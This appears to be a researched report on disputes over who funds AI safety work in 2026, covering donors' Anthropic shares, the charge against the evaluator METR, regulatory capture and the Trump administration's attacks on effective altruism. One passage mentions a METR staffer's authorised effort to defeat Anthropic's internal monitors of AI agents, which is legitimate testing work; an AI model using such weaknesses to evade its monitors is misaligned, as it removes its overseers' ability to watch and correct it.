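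Transformer's reporter also went to one of the group's protests, against a data centre in New Jersey in July, where more than 30 people marched through wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Few of those she spoke to knew much about Humans First beyond its name. The local organiser, Renee Spaziani, had come because of the data centre and learned only that day who Kremer was. A Republican consultant had claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in the group's photographs were AI-generated.

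Humans First is best described as a sponsored organisation with real followers. It could settle most of the remaining doubt by publishing the size and terms of the loan and the names of any other funders. Kremer has accused her critics of taking money from big AI companies, which makes her silence on these details harder to defend.

### When the source of a claim matters

Even if Sacks were right about everything so far, and a few donors had paid for a coordinated campaign that frightened the public, it would not follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A roof may leak even if the homeowner heard about it from a dishonest salesman.

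Readers can mistake a history of an idea for evidence against the idea, even when the historian does not present it that way. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) examines the founding texts of existential risk studies and traces present fears about AI to effective altruism and longtermism, the concern with people who will live far in the future. This history helps explain why the field asks the questions it does, and perhaps why it neglects others, but whether a powerful AI system could escape control depends on how such systems work.

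A sceptic can give reasons to think a belief is false and then explain why people hold it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on an effective altruist forum, does this. It argues that any estimate of the risk should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct, then asks why so many clever people think otherwise. The argument from past survival is weak against a technology with no precedent, and the post admits that it offers only mild comfort, but it does address the risk itself.

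DataRepublican argues that effective altruists multiply a tiny chance of extinction by an almost infinite loss, so that any chance above zero outweighs everything else, and that nobody can prove the chance is zero. This is a real weakness in some reasoning about the far future. The criticism does not apply to people who think the chance is 10 per cent, since a risk of that size would justify considerable caution on ordinary assumptions. However, hardly anyone outside the field can tell whether 10 per cent is a sensible figure.

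This is where the source becomes fair evidence. Someone who cannot check a claim has to rely on the person making it, and it is then reasonable to ask whether that person would say the same if it were false. Probability theory makes this exact. Let p be the listener's initial probability that a danger is real, a the chance that an expert warns of it if it is real, and b the chance that the expert warns of it anyway if it is not. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the probability at

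pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the probability that the danger is real is 10 per cent, and that an expert would warn 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. A warning then raises the probability to 31 per cent. An expert whose salary depends on alarm might warn 60 per cent of the time even if the danger were not real, in which case a warning raises the probability only to 13 per cent. If the expert would be equally likely to warn either way, the probability stays at 10 per cent. On these assumptions, a donor's money can make a warning uninformative, but it cannot make the warning evidence of safety, which is how Sacks uses it.

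How much to discount a claim because of who funded it depends on whether others can check it. The break-in at Hugging Face left records that investigators with different funders could examine, so it hardly matters who funds METR. A forecast of extinction has no such records behind it, so the forecaster's circumstances matter more. Wider surveys of experts help a little. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from around the world over three rounds in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power and false information. Most of these would be familiar concerns to the donors in this dispute. It would have been difficult for the donors to buy the opinions of 272 experts, though the experts could still share a bias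 that nobody paid for.

The same test applies to those who say that the danger is exaggerated, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. It also applies to the AI companies, although critics disagree about whether fear of AI helps or hurts them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the companies promote distant catastrophes themselves. Cigarette makers in the 1950s sowed doubt about the harm their products did, whereas AI companies, he says, flood the debate with possible future risks. He believes fear of extinction serves the industry, while Sacks sees it as a weapon against the industry. Both men can name people who gain from the fear, but this does not show how large the danger is.

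## Donors who own shares in AI companies

Some donors to AI safety work own shares in AI companies, or once did. If the warnings and rules their grants promote made those shares more valuable, the donors would have a financial reason to keep giving.

A donor's shares in AI companies would be a conflict of interest even if they never affected a grant. MIT requires its staff to avoid or mitigate financial conflicts whether they are "real or perceived", partly to protect the public's trust. A grant that would make little sense if the donor didn't own the shares would be evidence that the donor had acted on the conflict.

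### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017 Good Ventures gave OpenAI $30 million, spread over three years. According to Newsio, Open Philanthropy said it wanted a role in how OpenAI approached safety and governance. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. OpenAI had started as a non-profit and the money was a donation, so Good Ventures received no shares in return. But Karnofsky helped oversee an AI developer while Open Philanthropy paid outside groups to study the dangers of AI.

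Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, whose founders had promised to take more care over safety than their rivals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, invested $500 million. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 and used the proceeds to repay customers, Fortune reported. FTX's creditors therefore gained at least 77 per cent on the investment, and more if the sale did not cover the whole holding. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund made AI grants in 2022, so he had the same kind of conflict of interest that critics now attribute to Moskovitz.

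Karnofsky is tied to Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, who is its president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky now works there too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that her disclosed holding before the company's listing was about 241 million shares, or 3.6 per cent of the main class of stock, including options and stock units that belong to her husband. His household therefore stood to gain from Anthropic's success while he was still helping to run Open Philanthropy. This was a more personal conflict than one arising from a foundation's shares, although the founders' later pledge to give away most of their equity would reduce it.

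People who make grants, receive them and work at Anthropic also often know one another. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Amanda Askell of Anthropic was once married to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, and these social ties do not give donors any money.

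### How much the stake is worth

Nobody outside the foundation seems to know how many Anthropic shares Moskovitz and Tuna gave away. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays what Forbes worked out. The couple moved their stake into an unnamed non-profit vehicle in early 2025. In November 2025 Forbes estimated its value at $500 million, and later it put an upper limit on the holding of 0.8 per cent of the company. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. At that valuation the upper limit comes to

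0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion

The two Forbes figures are hard to reconcile. A 0.8 per cent stake is worth $500 million only if Anthropic is worth $62.5 billion, but by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion. Either the stake is well below 0.8 per cent or Forbes used an old valuation in November. If the $500 million was up to date, the stake was at least about 0.13 per cent, assuming Anthropic was worth no more in November than in February. The table shows both possibilities and does not account for shares issued since, which would reduce the percentages.

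| Valuation of Anthropic | Stake of 0.13% | Stake of 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| $380 billion (February 2026) | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $965 billion (May 2026) | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1.5 trillion (November 2026 listing) | $2.0 billion | $12.0 billion |

The stake could have been worth at most $7.7 billion in May, but critics tend to quote that figure as if it were an estimate.

When the size of the holding became an issue, Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Since 1969 American law has barred private foundations from most financial dealings with their main donors, so he and Tuna cannot simply take the profits back. But the foundation can still gain, and someone who cares deeply about a cause may want money for it as much as other people want money for themselves. If a stake of $7.7 billion rose by 10%, Good Ventures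 would have another $770 million to give away, nearly twice Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, pointed out that the shares did not go to Coefficient itself. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* describes Coefficient as a limited liability company with several affiliated non-profits. Good Ventures is legally separate. Berger's correction matters for anyone reading the accounts, but it makes less difference to the conflict of interest, because the couple supply most of Coefficient's money and sit on its boards.

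### The charge against METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. On 14 September Kevin Bass, who writes a Substack newsletter, replied with a long post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. Bass (2026) said he had audited Anthropic's finances and called for a congressional investigation. The New York Post repeated the accusation against METR. Protos, which covers cryptocurrency, reported Bass's claims but said it had not checked them.

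Bass argued that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and that Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of what he calls the "Anthropic Network". He concluded that METR's funders would shrink or disappear if Anthropic failed, so METR cannot risk harming the company and nobody should treat its reviews as independent. He also described a feedback loop in which a rise in Anthropic's shares gives its network more money to spend on alarming the public about AI, which increases public demand for evaluators.

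#### Checking the money

Bass's claim about the portfolio was probably too strong at the time. Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets, but it groups private investments into general categories and does not list Anthropic by name. If the filing included the stake at $500 million, the other assets were worth $9.6 billion, and a stake of $7.7 billion would have been 45 per cent of the new total. At the November listing price, the same holding would be 56 per cent, so Bass may be right now if the stake is at Forbes's upper limit. With the smaller stake in the table, the share would be only 17 per cent.

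Bass also wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no compensation for assessing their risks. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a looser rule in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. Under that rule, METR would accept donations from some of these employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and employees' donations had to stay below half of METR's funding.

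Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, so the phrase "on Anthropic's payroll" would be accurate about Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

METR's first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its share was about $17 million of a $38 million joint project with RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million more in commitments from the previous six months. Protos doubled this to $142 million a year, but that assumes METR will keep raising money at the same rate, and donors often spread a commitment over several years.

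METR's list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on it. This is good evidence that Moskovitz is not METR's main funder, though the list also refers to "many others", leaves some of them unnamed and gives no amounts. The list also does not show who funded the team's work before December 2023, when the team was still part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

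Money from Anthropic's investors can still reach METR indirectly. The list includes recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main round Tallinn and Moskovitz now fund together. If METR published the size of each gift, readers could judge how much this matters.

#### Would METR go easy on Anthropic?

METR could not tell from even a large Moskovitz donation which conclusion to reach. Bass says METR wants Anthropic's shares to rise, which would lead it to write gentle reviews, but he also says that METR and its allies profit from fear, which would lead it to write alarming ones. He can explain a reassuring report as protecting the share price and a frightening one as feeding the hype, so no report METR could write would count against his theory.

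A better test is whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than its competitors. METR has published three reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. In early 2026, one of its staff also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published that result in March, though an evaluator determined to protect Anthropic would have had a reason to withhold it. But a few published criticisms cannot show what METR left out. A proper comparison would need METR's findings on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made with similar access to each company.

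#### Access as a source of pressure

METR's need for access to AI companies' systems probably gives it more reason to stay on good terms with them than Moskovitz's shares do. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give METR what it calls a significant quantity of free tokens, which are computing credit for running AI models. Researchers who study the inside of a company also need the company to give them access.

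The early arrangements for evaluating AI models were weak. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said people should not consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, without the access it needed for a proper evaluation or the right to tell outsiders what it found.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 are much better. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish,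 so these rights came from some bargaining.

Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Protos reported that the agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic could decline to renew it after an unwelcome report. Losing a developer would hurt METR, but it has some protection because it works with several. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

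### Would regulation make the shares more valuable?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they cover. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump now say that "doomers" promote regulation that will favour Anthropic. Anthropic replies that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. The super PACs' backers also have a financial interest in the rules, and any profits would go to them.

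If the charge is to include donors such as Moskovitz, the rules their grantees want must raise the value of Anthropic's shares. A simple model helps here. Treat a company's value as the size of the market multiplied by the company's share of it. If a rule shrinks the market by a fraction m and increases Anthropic's share by a fraction r, shareholders gain only when

(1 − m)(1 + r) > 1, or r > m ÷ (1 − m)

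For Anthropic to gain from a rule that shrank the market by a fifth, its market share would have to grow by more than a quarter. If the rule halved the market, its share would have to more than double. Regulatory capture is therefore most plausible for rules that burden competitors without slowing the industry much.

| Proposal | How Anthropic's shares might gain | How they might lose |
|---|---|---|
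| Mandatory outside evaluation | Anthropic already has evaluators, and rivals would have to catch up | Bad findings could delay its products |
| Licences for the most powerful models | Fewer new competitors | A regulator could refuse Anthropic a licence |
| Export controls on chips | Chinese rivals would have less computing power | Slower sales abroad if other countries retaliate |
| An industry-wide slowdown | Rivals could not overtake it | Revenue would grow more slowly while its bills stayed the same |
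| A halt to work on superintelligence | Hardly at all | It could no longer build its most ambitious products |

Mandatory evaluation fits the critics' theory best. Anthropic has already hired staff, written risk reports and given outside evaluators access, so a law requiring every company to do the same would cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. Whether the law would hurt start-ups depends on the threshold at which it applies, as with the 2023 licensing plan.

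A slowdown is much harder to explain as a way to enrich shareholders. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's pre-listing filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The company would probably owe most of that money even if a law limited its revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concluded from the same filing that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A limit on automated AI research would directly obstruct that plan.

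On thezvi's reading, Anthropic is willing to host evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A critic can find this suspicious, since a shared slowdown would keep Anthropic near the front. But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would probably set the same condition, because slowing down alone would only lose customers to a less careful rival.

The donors' shareholdings also don't easily explain some of their choices. Tallinn wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, which would limit what Anthropic could sell, and some groups in the field want an immediate halt to any work on superintelligence. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is now funding the donors' political opponents. If he still holds many Meta shares, a law that helped Anthropic at Meta's expense would have a mixed effect on his wealth.

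Anthropic's position on regulation may also harm the company. Hoffman and colleagues list "Trump risk" alongside giant losses among the main points of the filing. A company that cared only about profit might have taken a position the president liked better.

The evidence for the charge is therefore mixed when grantees support light rules, and it points against the charge when they support a slowdown or a halt. Whatever their motives, Moskovitz and Tallinn would still benefit from some of the policies their grantees support, so readers of those grantees' work have good reason to want to know about the shares.

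### Safeguards against the conflict

The main safeguard so far is that Moskovitz and Tuna gave their shares to a foundation. This addresses the concern about personal profit, but the foundation still has a financial interest in the shares. Four other remedies are common.

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures, and it is only partly in place. Moskovitz has publicly confirmed that the foundation holds Anthropic shares, but journalists can only guess at the size of the stake. Good Ventures could publish the number of shares once a year. Coefficient Giving could mention the holding whenever it announces a grant for AI policy work, and its grantees could do so in reports that discuss Anthropic. METR has promised to disclose, in its assessments of companies, any conflict of interest it cannot remove. That is a good model, though it would work better if the promise clearly covered donors'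 investments as well as those of staff.

Recusal means that a person with a stake takes no part in a decision that could affect it. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of the relevant work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their services, so Apollo accepts a conflict that METR avoids. There seems to be no published rule that requires Moskovitz and Tuna to recuse themselves from decisions about AI policy grants. Such a rule would be awkward, because AI is one of their main causes and the money comes from their foundation. A narrower rule could cover grants to evaluators of Anthropic and to groups that campaign on laws affecting the company.

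Divestment would remove the financial conflict entirely. Good Ventures does not appear to have announced a plan to sell, although selling should be easier now that the shares trade on a stock exchange. The objection is that selling early could leave less money for the causes it supports. If the stake really grew from $500 million to $7.7 billion, selling at the lower value would have cost the foundation $7.2 billion, considerably more than Moskovitz and Tuna have given away in their lives. That objection weakens once most of the gain has been made. The foundation could sell in stages on dates fixed in advance, so that nobody could suspect it of timing its grants or sales to suit the share price.

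In a blind holding, an independent manager decides when to buy and sell without telling the owner. This works well for a politician with a varied portfolio. It does little at first for donors with a single well-known stake, because they know exactly what they put in. It becomes useful only after the manager has had time to sell and the donors can no longer be sure how much is left. Good Ventures has not announced an arrangement of this kind either.

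Evaluators need different rules from donors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the equity and financial conditions, but its need for access makes operational independence harder. A pooled fund that every large developer had to pay into would be a stronger arrangement, especially if a public body assigned evaluators to companies.

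Many more groups will soon face these questions. Anthropic says that about a fifth of its stock, including shares pledged by founders and employees, will go to public benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). That stock is worth about $300 billion at the listing price. The company has ruled out spending its own new fund on lobbying or political donations, but when it announced the plan, it had not explained who would govern the fund. Company leaders can also hold voting power over shares that have been given away. Financial Express reported that Dario Amodei can vote about 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds because he has irrevocable proxies over them.

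METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, which rules out much of this wealth as a source of funding. Other safety groups now have to decide whether to do the same. Those that refuse will find it harder to reduce their dependence on Good Ventures, which also owns Anthropic shares.

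## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. In November 2025, David Sacks had described distrust of AI as manufactured (Fortune, 2025), but he was one adviser posting on X. This time the message also came from an official Defense Department account and a cabinet secretary.

### From a slogan to a memo

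The attacks followed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September and, three days later, Dario Amodei's call for slower development. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed with Amodei, as did Elon Musk.

Trump rejected the idea on Monday 14 September. According to Scribner, he called fear of AI a hoax like "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, and told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over". By the next day the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had posted a picture of Trump saluting with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Singer wrote in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he at first took the post for satire.

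Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Singer dates the interview to 15 September and thinks it was the first public attempt to blame effective altruism for Amodei's proposal. The account @DoWCTO posted both the slogan and a clip of the interview. Its name suggests that it belongs to the department's chief technology officer, so Michael's office was probably behind at least those posts. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as "the enemy". The posts alone do not show whether the White House directed them.

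Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called effective altruism "defective altruism", according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist reprinted by Hindustan Times. Forlini also quotes him complaining of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission". He seems to be referring to Anthropic's refusal in February to lift its restrictions on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that need no human intervention. The Pentagon's hostility to the movement therefore probably stems partly from its earlier dispute with Anthropic.

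In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported on it for Axios on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. According to Singer, its title describes it as an opposition research file, meaning a collection of damaging material about an opponent. According to the memo, the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network, and called the family and professional ties around the company "the Anthropic knot". It also brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without connecting Amodei to any of them, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried.

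#### Who wrote the memo

Curi and Caputo, who had the document, reported that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote it. AFP, in an article that Khaleej Times carried on 9 November, called it "a White House memo" but offered no other evidence about its origin, so Curi and Caputo's account is better. AFP's phrase is accurate only in that people in the White House were passing the memo around.

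Axios did not name the adviser. Its sources said Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. The midterm elections were six weeks away, and the memo looks like campaign material. The reported portions contain no instructions to any agency.

### Money, beliefs and China

The campaign grew out of complaints about donors, but its official part had little to do with money. The table groups the statements the press reported according to their main theme.

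| Speaker or document | Main theme | Donors' money |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | The danger is a hoax | Not mentioned |
| Defense Department posts | Patriotism and American dominance in AI | Not mentioned |
| Michael | A dystopian ideology | Not mentioned |
| Hegseth | Pressure on the military | Not mentioned |
| Sacks | Regulation that would handicap America | Implied by "Doomer Industrial Complex" |
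| The memo | Values far from the mainstream, and Anthropic's leaders | Touched on through Bankman-Fried and Daniela Amodei's husband, a former philanthropy chief |

Only Sacks's phrase gives the funders much prominence. The press focused more on the money. On 15 September Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported for Fox News that critics saw a coordinated campaign with ties to a Democratic "megadonor". Two days later Crozier (2026) argued much the same in the Washington Examiner, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The New York Post used the phrase "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller used "The AI Doomsday Cartel". These articles and the Pentagon's posts appeared within days of each other, but everyone involved was reacting to the same news, so the timing is weak evidence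 of coordination, just as it was for Coxon's supporters.

The administration's policy argument was about China. According to Scribner, officials believe that the worldview behind AI safety would let China overtake America. Forlini adds the worry that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies have pushed up. In her view, opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

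Effective altruism is an easy political target. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists were left-leaning, 75 per cent were white and just under 69 per cent were men, with an average age of 32. Some effective altruists have argued for open borders.

The memo's caricature is partly accurate. Effective altruists do think that distance makes no moral difference, and most of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to causes other than AI, especially global health. The line about hypothetical future people describes fewer effective altruists. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 of them in which 61 per cent favoured directing the movement's resources to the present suffering of people and animals, and 35 per cent favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He accepts that the movement has since become much more concerned about AI.

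### Divisions inside the administration

While the Pentagon was posting slogans mocking people who worried about the dangers of AI, some of Trump's most senior aides shared those worries. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had met almost daily for months with officials concerned about the lack of safeguards.

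The meetings began after Sacks persuaded Trump, in a last-minute phone call in May, to drop an executive order that would have tightened oversight of new AI models. Wiles and Bessent later got Trump to sign a more limited version, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then joined them in pressing for more. They lost again when Trump, on the advice of Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, rejected a proposed regulator that the industry would have funded. Musk had just agreed with Amodei about slowing down, but he could want a slower pace and still dislike this particular regulator.

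The Daily Beast points out that Sacks remained financially tied to a venture capital firm with large AI holdings while he helped write the government's rules for AI. Critics make a similar charge against Moskovitz, but Sacks held a government post.

Congress was also divided, but not along party lines. In the week of the Pentagon's post, three Republicans and seven Democrats in the House asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley was already leading an investigation of OpenAI over the July break-in. A Republican committee chair who targeted the movement's donors would therefore have to explain why fellow Republicans shared the donors' concern.

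### Replies from Singer, the movement and The Economist

Singer replied that the memo exaggerated his importance and dug up his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects without showing that they had influenced the movement. He also found it strange that a government that had created a Department of Government Efficiency would object to effectiveness. He has often criticised some effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction, but he now thinks controlling AI is no longer a distant concern. He fears making it a partisan issue will prevent the international cooperation it needs.

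Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," he told AFP, and he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. He also said that global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI. That was true, but Coefficient Giving forecasts that in 2026 AI will receive roughly as much as GiveWell's health charities.

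The Economist thought the administration's attacks "too crude" but called the movement "admirable, but dangerous". It credited effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress and taking the risks seriously. Its main objection was that nobody can precisely estimate consequences for billions of people across centuries and, like DataRepublican, it objected to letting a tiny chance of extinction outweigh everything else. It also feared that some effective altruists in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with the technology. This last criticism is more serious than the Pentagon's, but it concerns who controls the AI companies and would apply equally if a thousand small donors had paid for AI safety research.

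### What the government could do to a donor

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that a congressional committee, the tax authority or a prosecutor had taken a formal step against Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures or their grantees over their AI work. Protos reported a call for a congressional inquiry into METR's funding in September, but it came from Kevin Bass, a private individual. Congressional subpoenas usually become public quickly, but tax examinations are confidential and grand juries work in secret, so the lack of announcements is weaker evidence that no tax or criminal investigation had begun.

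The government does have several powers it could use, and it has recently used most of them on other non-profits.

#### Requests, subpoenas and the Sixteen Thirty Fund

A House committee normally starts with a letter asking for documents. If the answers don't satisfy the chair, a subpoena can follow, which makes the request compulsory. The committee can then summon people to testify under oath. If someone still refuses, the House can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. The committee must be gathering information for its legislative work, but chairs can usually claim this easily.

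The House Oversight Committee requested and then subpoenaed documents from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a left-leaning 501(c)(4) that paid online influencers through a programme called Chorus. According to the committee's *Comer Subpoenas Sixteen Thirty Fund Documents Related to Dark Money Operation*, the request was made on 18 November 2025. The fund produced 135 pages, less than one a day by the committee's count, so the subpoena came in April 2026 or later. James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, also accused the fund of trying to mislead the committee about Chorus's legal structure. His stated legislative purpose was to find gaps in the rules on campaign finance disclosure, including how to tell journalists from paid campaigners.

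That purpose would suit an inquiry into AI advocacy well, since some online creators have taken money to talk about the risks of AI and the Tarbell Center pays reporters. But Comer relied on evidence that Chorus's influencers had promoted candidates and parties in elections. Creators who discuss AI without backing a candidate do not raise the same question about campaign finance.

#### The Singham inquiry

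The House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, has gone further in its inquiry into Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing groups. The committee suspects his network of promoting the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. In July 2026 it subpoenaed The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental after they declined to hand over financial records. Zhang reported for The Epoch Times that the chairman, Jason Smith, gave the groups until 20 October to comply and threatened to question 21 people under oath.

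Two of the groups refused requests from Smith's committee. Vlădescu (2026), in *Două ONG-uri asociate miliardarului marxist Singham sfidează Congresul SUA*, relays Fox News' account of their letters, in which they accused the committee of violating the First Amendment by punishing them for their opinions. They remained open to narrower requests, and both asked supporters to help pay their lawyers. The committee says it is interested only in finances and control.

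In June, JNS's *Justice Dept launches grand jury probe into Shanghai-based businessman* cited a Fox News report that a federal grand jury was also investigating possible wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering in the network. A donor can therefore face congressional and criminal investigations at the same time, each with its own power to demand records.

The inquiry has since expanded to a dispute about AI. On 22 September Smith and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the Treasury and the IRS to investigate whether groups in the network had helped pay for opposition to American data centres. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) describes the letter with approval. It cites a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute that linked the Party for Socialism and Liberation to 21 campaigns in 14 states. The chairmen said these campaigns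 had contributed to ten moratoria and affected nearly $24 billion of proposed investment. The party's involvement in a local campaign does not show that it caused the result. RedState also notes that OpenAI had found Chinese accounts posting against data centres. OpenAI said the accounts exploited existing disputes, and it did not call ordinary opposition foreign-directed.

This letter seems to be the closest that formal government action has come to critics of AI. Moskovitz's case differs from Singham's in ways that would matter to a committee. Moskovitz is an American living in America, his foundation files public tax returns, and Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants. The committee's complaint about Singham is that his money passed through companies and donor-advised funds until, as one Republican member put it, "the original donor's name has been stripped away". An inquiry into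 foreign influence would fit Jaan Tallinn better, since he is Estonian, though he too gives openly and nobody has produced evidence that he acts for a government.

#### The tax authority

Congress cannot revoke a charity's tax exemption by letter, but its members can urge the IRS to do so. In September, for example, Mizell (2026) reported in *House Republicans press IRS to strip Middle East Children's Alliance* that the Ways and Means Committee wanted the agency to act against a charity over alleged ties to a Palestinian group on the American list of terrorist organisations. Federal law forbids the president and White House staff from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer, but it does not bind members of Congress in the same way. A charity can challenge a revocation in court, but in the meantime its donors lose the incentive of a tax deduction.

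In Fox News' *CodePink's Media Benjamin confirms getting 'serious' Treasury Department query over Cuba trip*, Bessent also says that the IRS will "demand that nonprofits know their grant recipients" and hold funders responsible if a recipient is violent or is "suppressing people's rights". A foundation that makes a general-support grant is not currently responsible for most of what the recipient does with the money, so this could be a large change for an organisation like Coefficient Giving, which has hundreds of grants.

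The size of the effect on AI safety groups would depend on the wording of the rule. A ban on funding violence would affect few of them. "Suppressing people's rights" is much vaguer, and critics have already accused a group with effective altruist origins of wanting to censor AI systems. Bessent is also one of the officials who want stronger AI safeguards, and the administration would have to work through the Treasury Department, which he runs, to use the IRS against AI safety donors.

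#### The memorandum on political violence

In September 2025, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump issued a presidential memorandum on political violence. It directs the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate people who carry out such violence and their "institutional and individual funders". *Trump’s ‘domestic terrorism’ memo chillingly targets people by ideology*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, points out that aiding a crime normally requires knowing about it. The memorandum does not change that requirement. It also lets the attorney general recommend designating a group as a "domestic terrorist organization", but no statute sets out a procedure for such a designation, a right to appeal it or any clear legal effect.

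Funding AI research is far removed from the violent conduct that the memorandum describes. But the memorandum lists "anti-Americanism" among the ideas that it says recur in such conduct, and a slogan that sets Americanism against effective altruism uses the same vocabulary. FIRE fears that donors will stop giving to avoid an investigation, whether or not the government could win a case.

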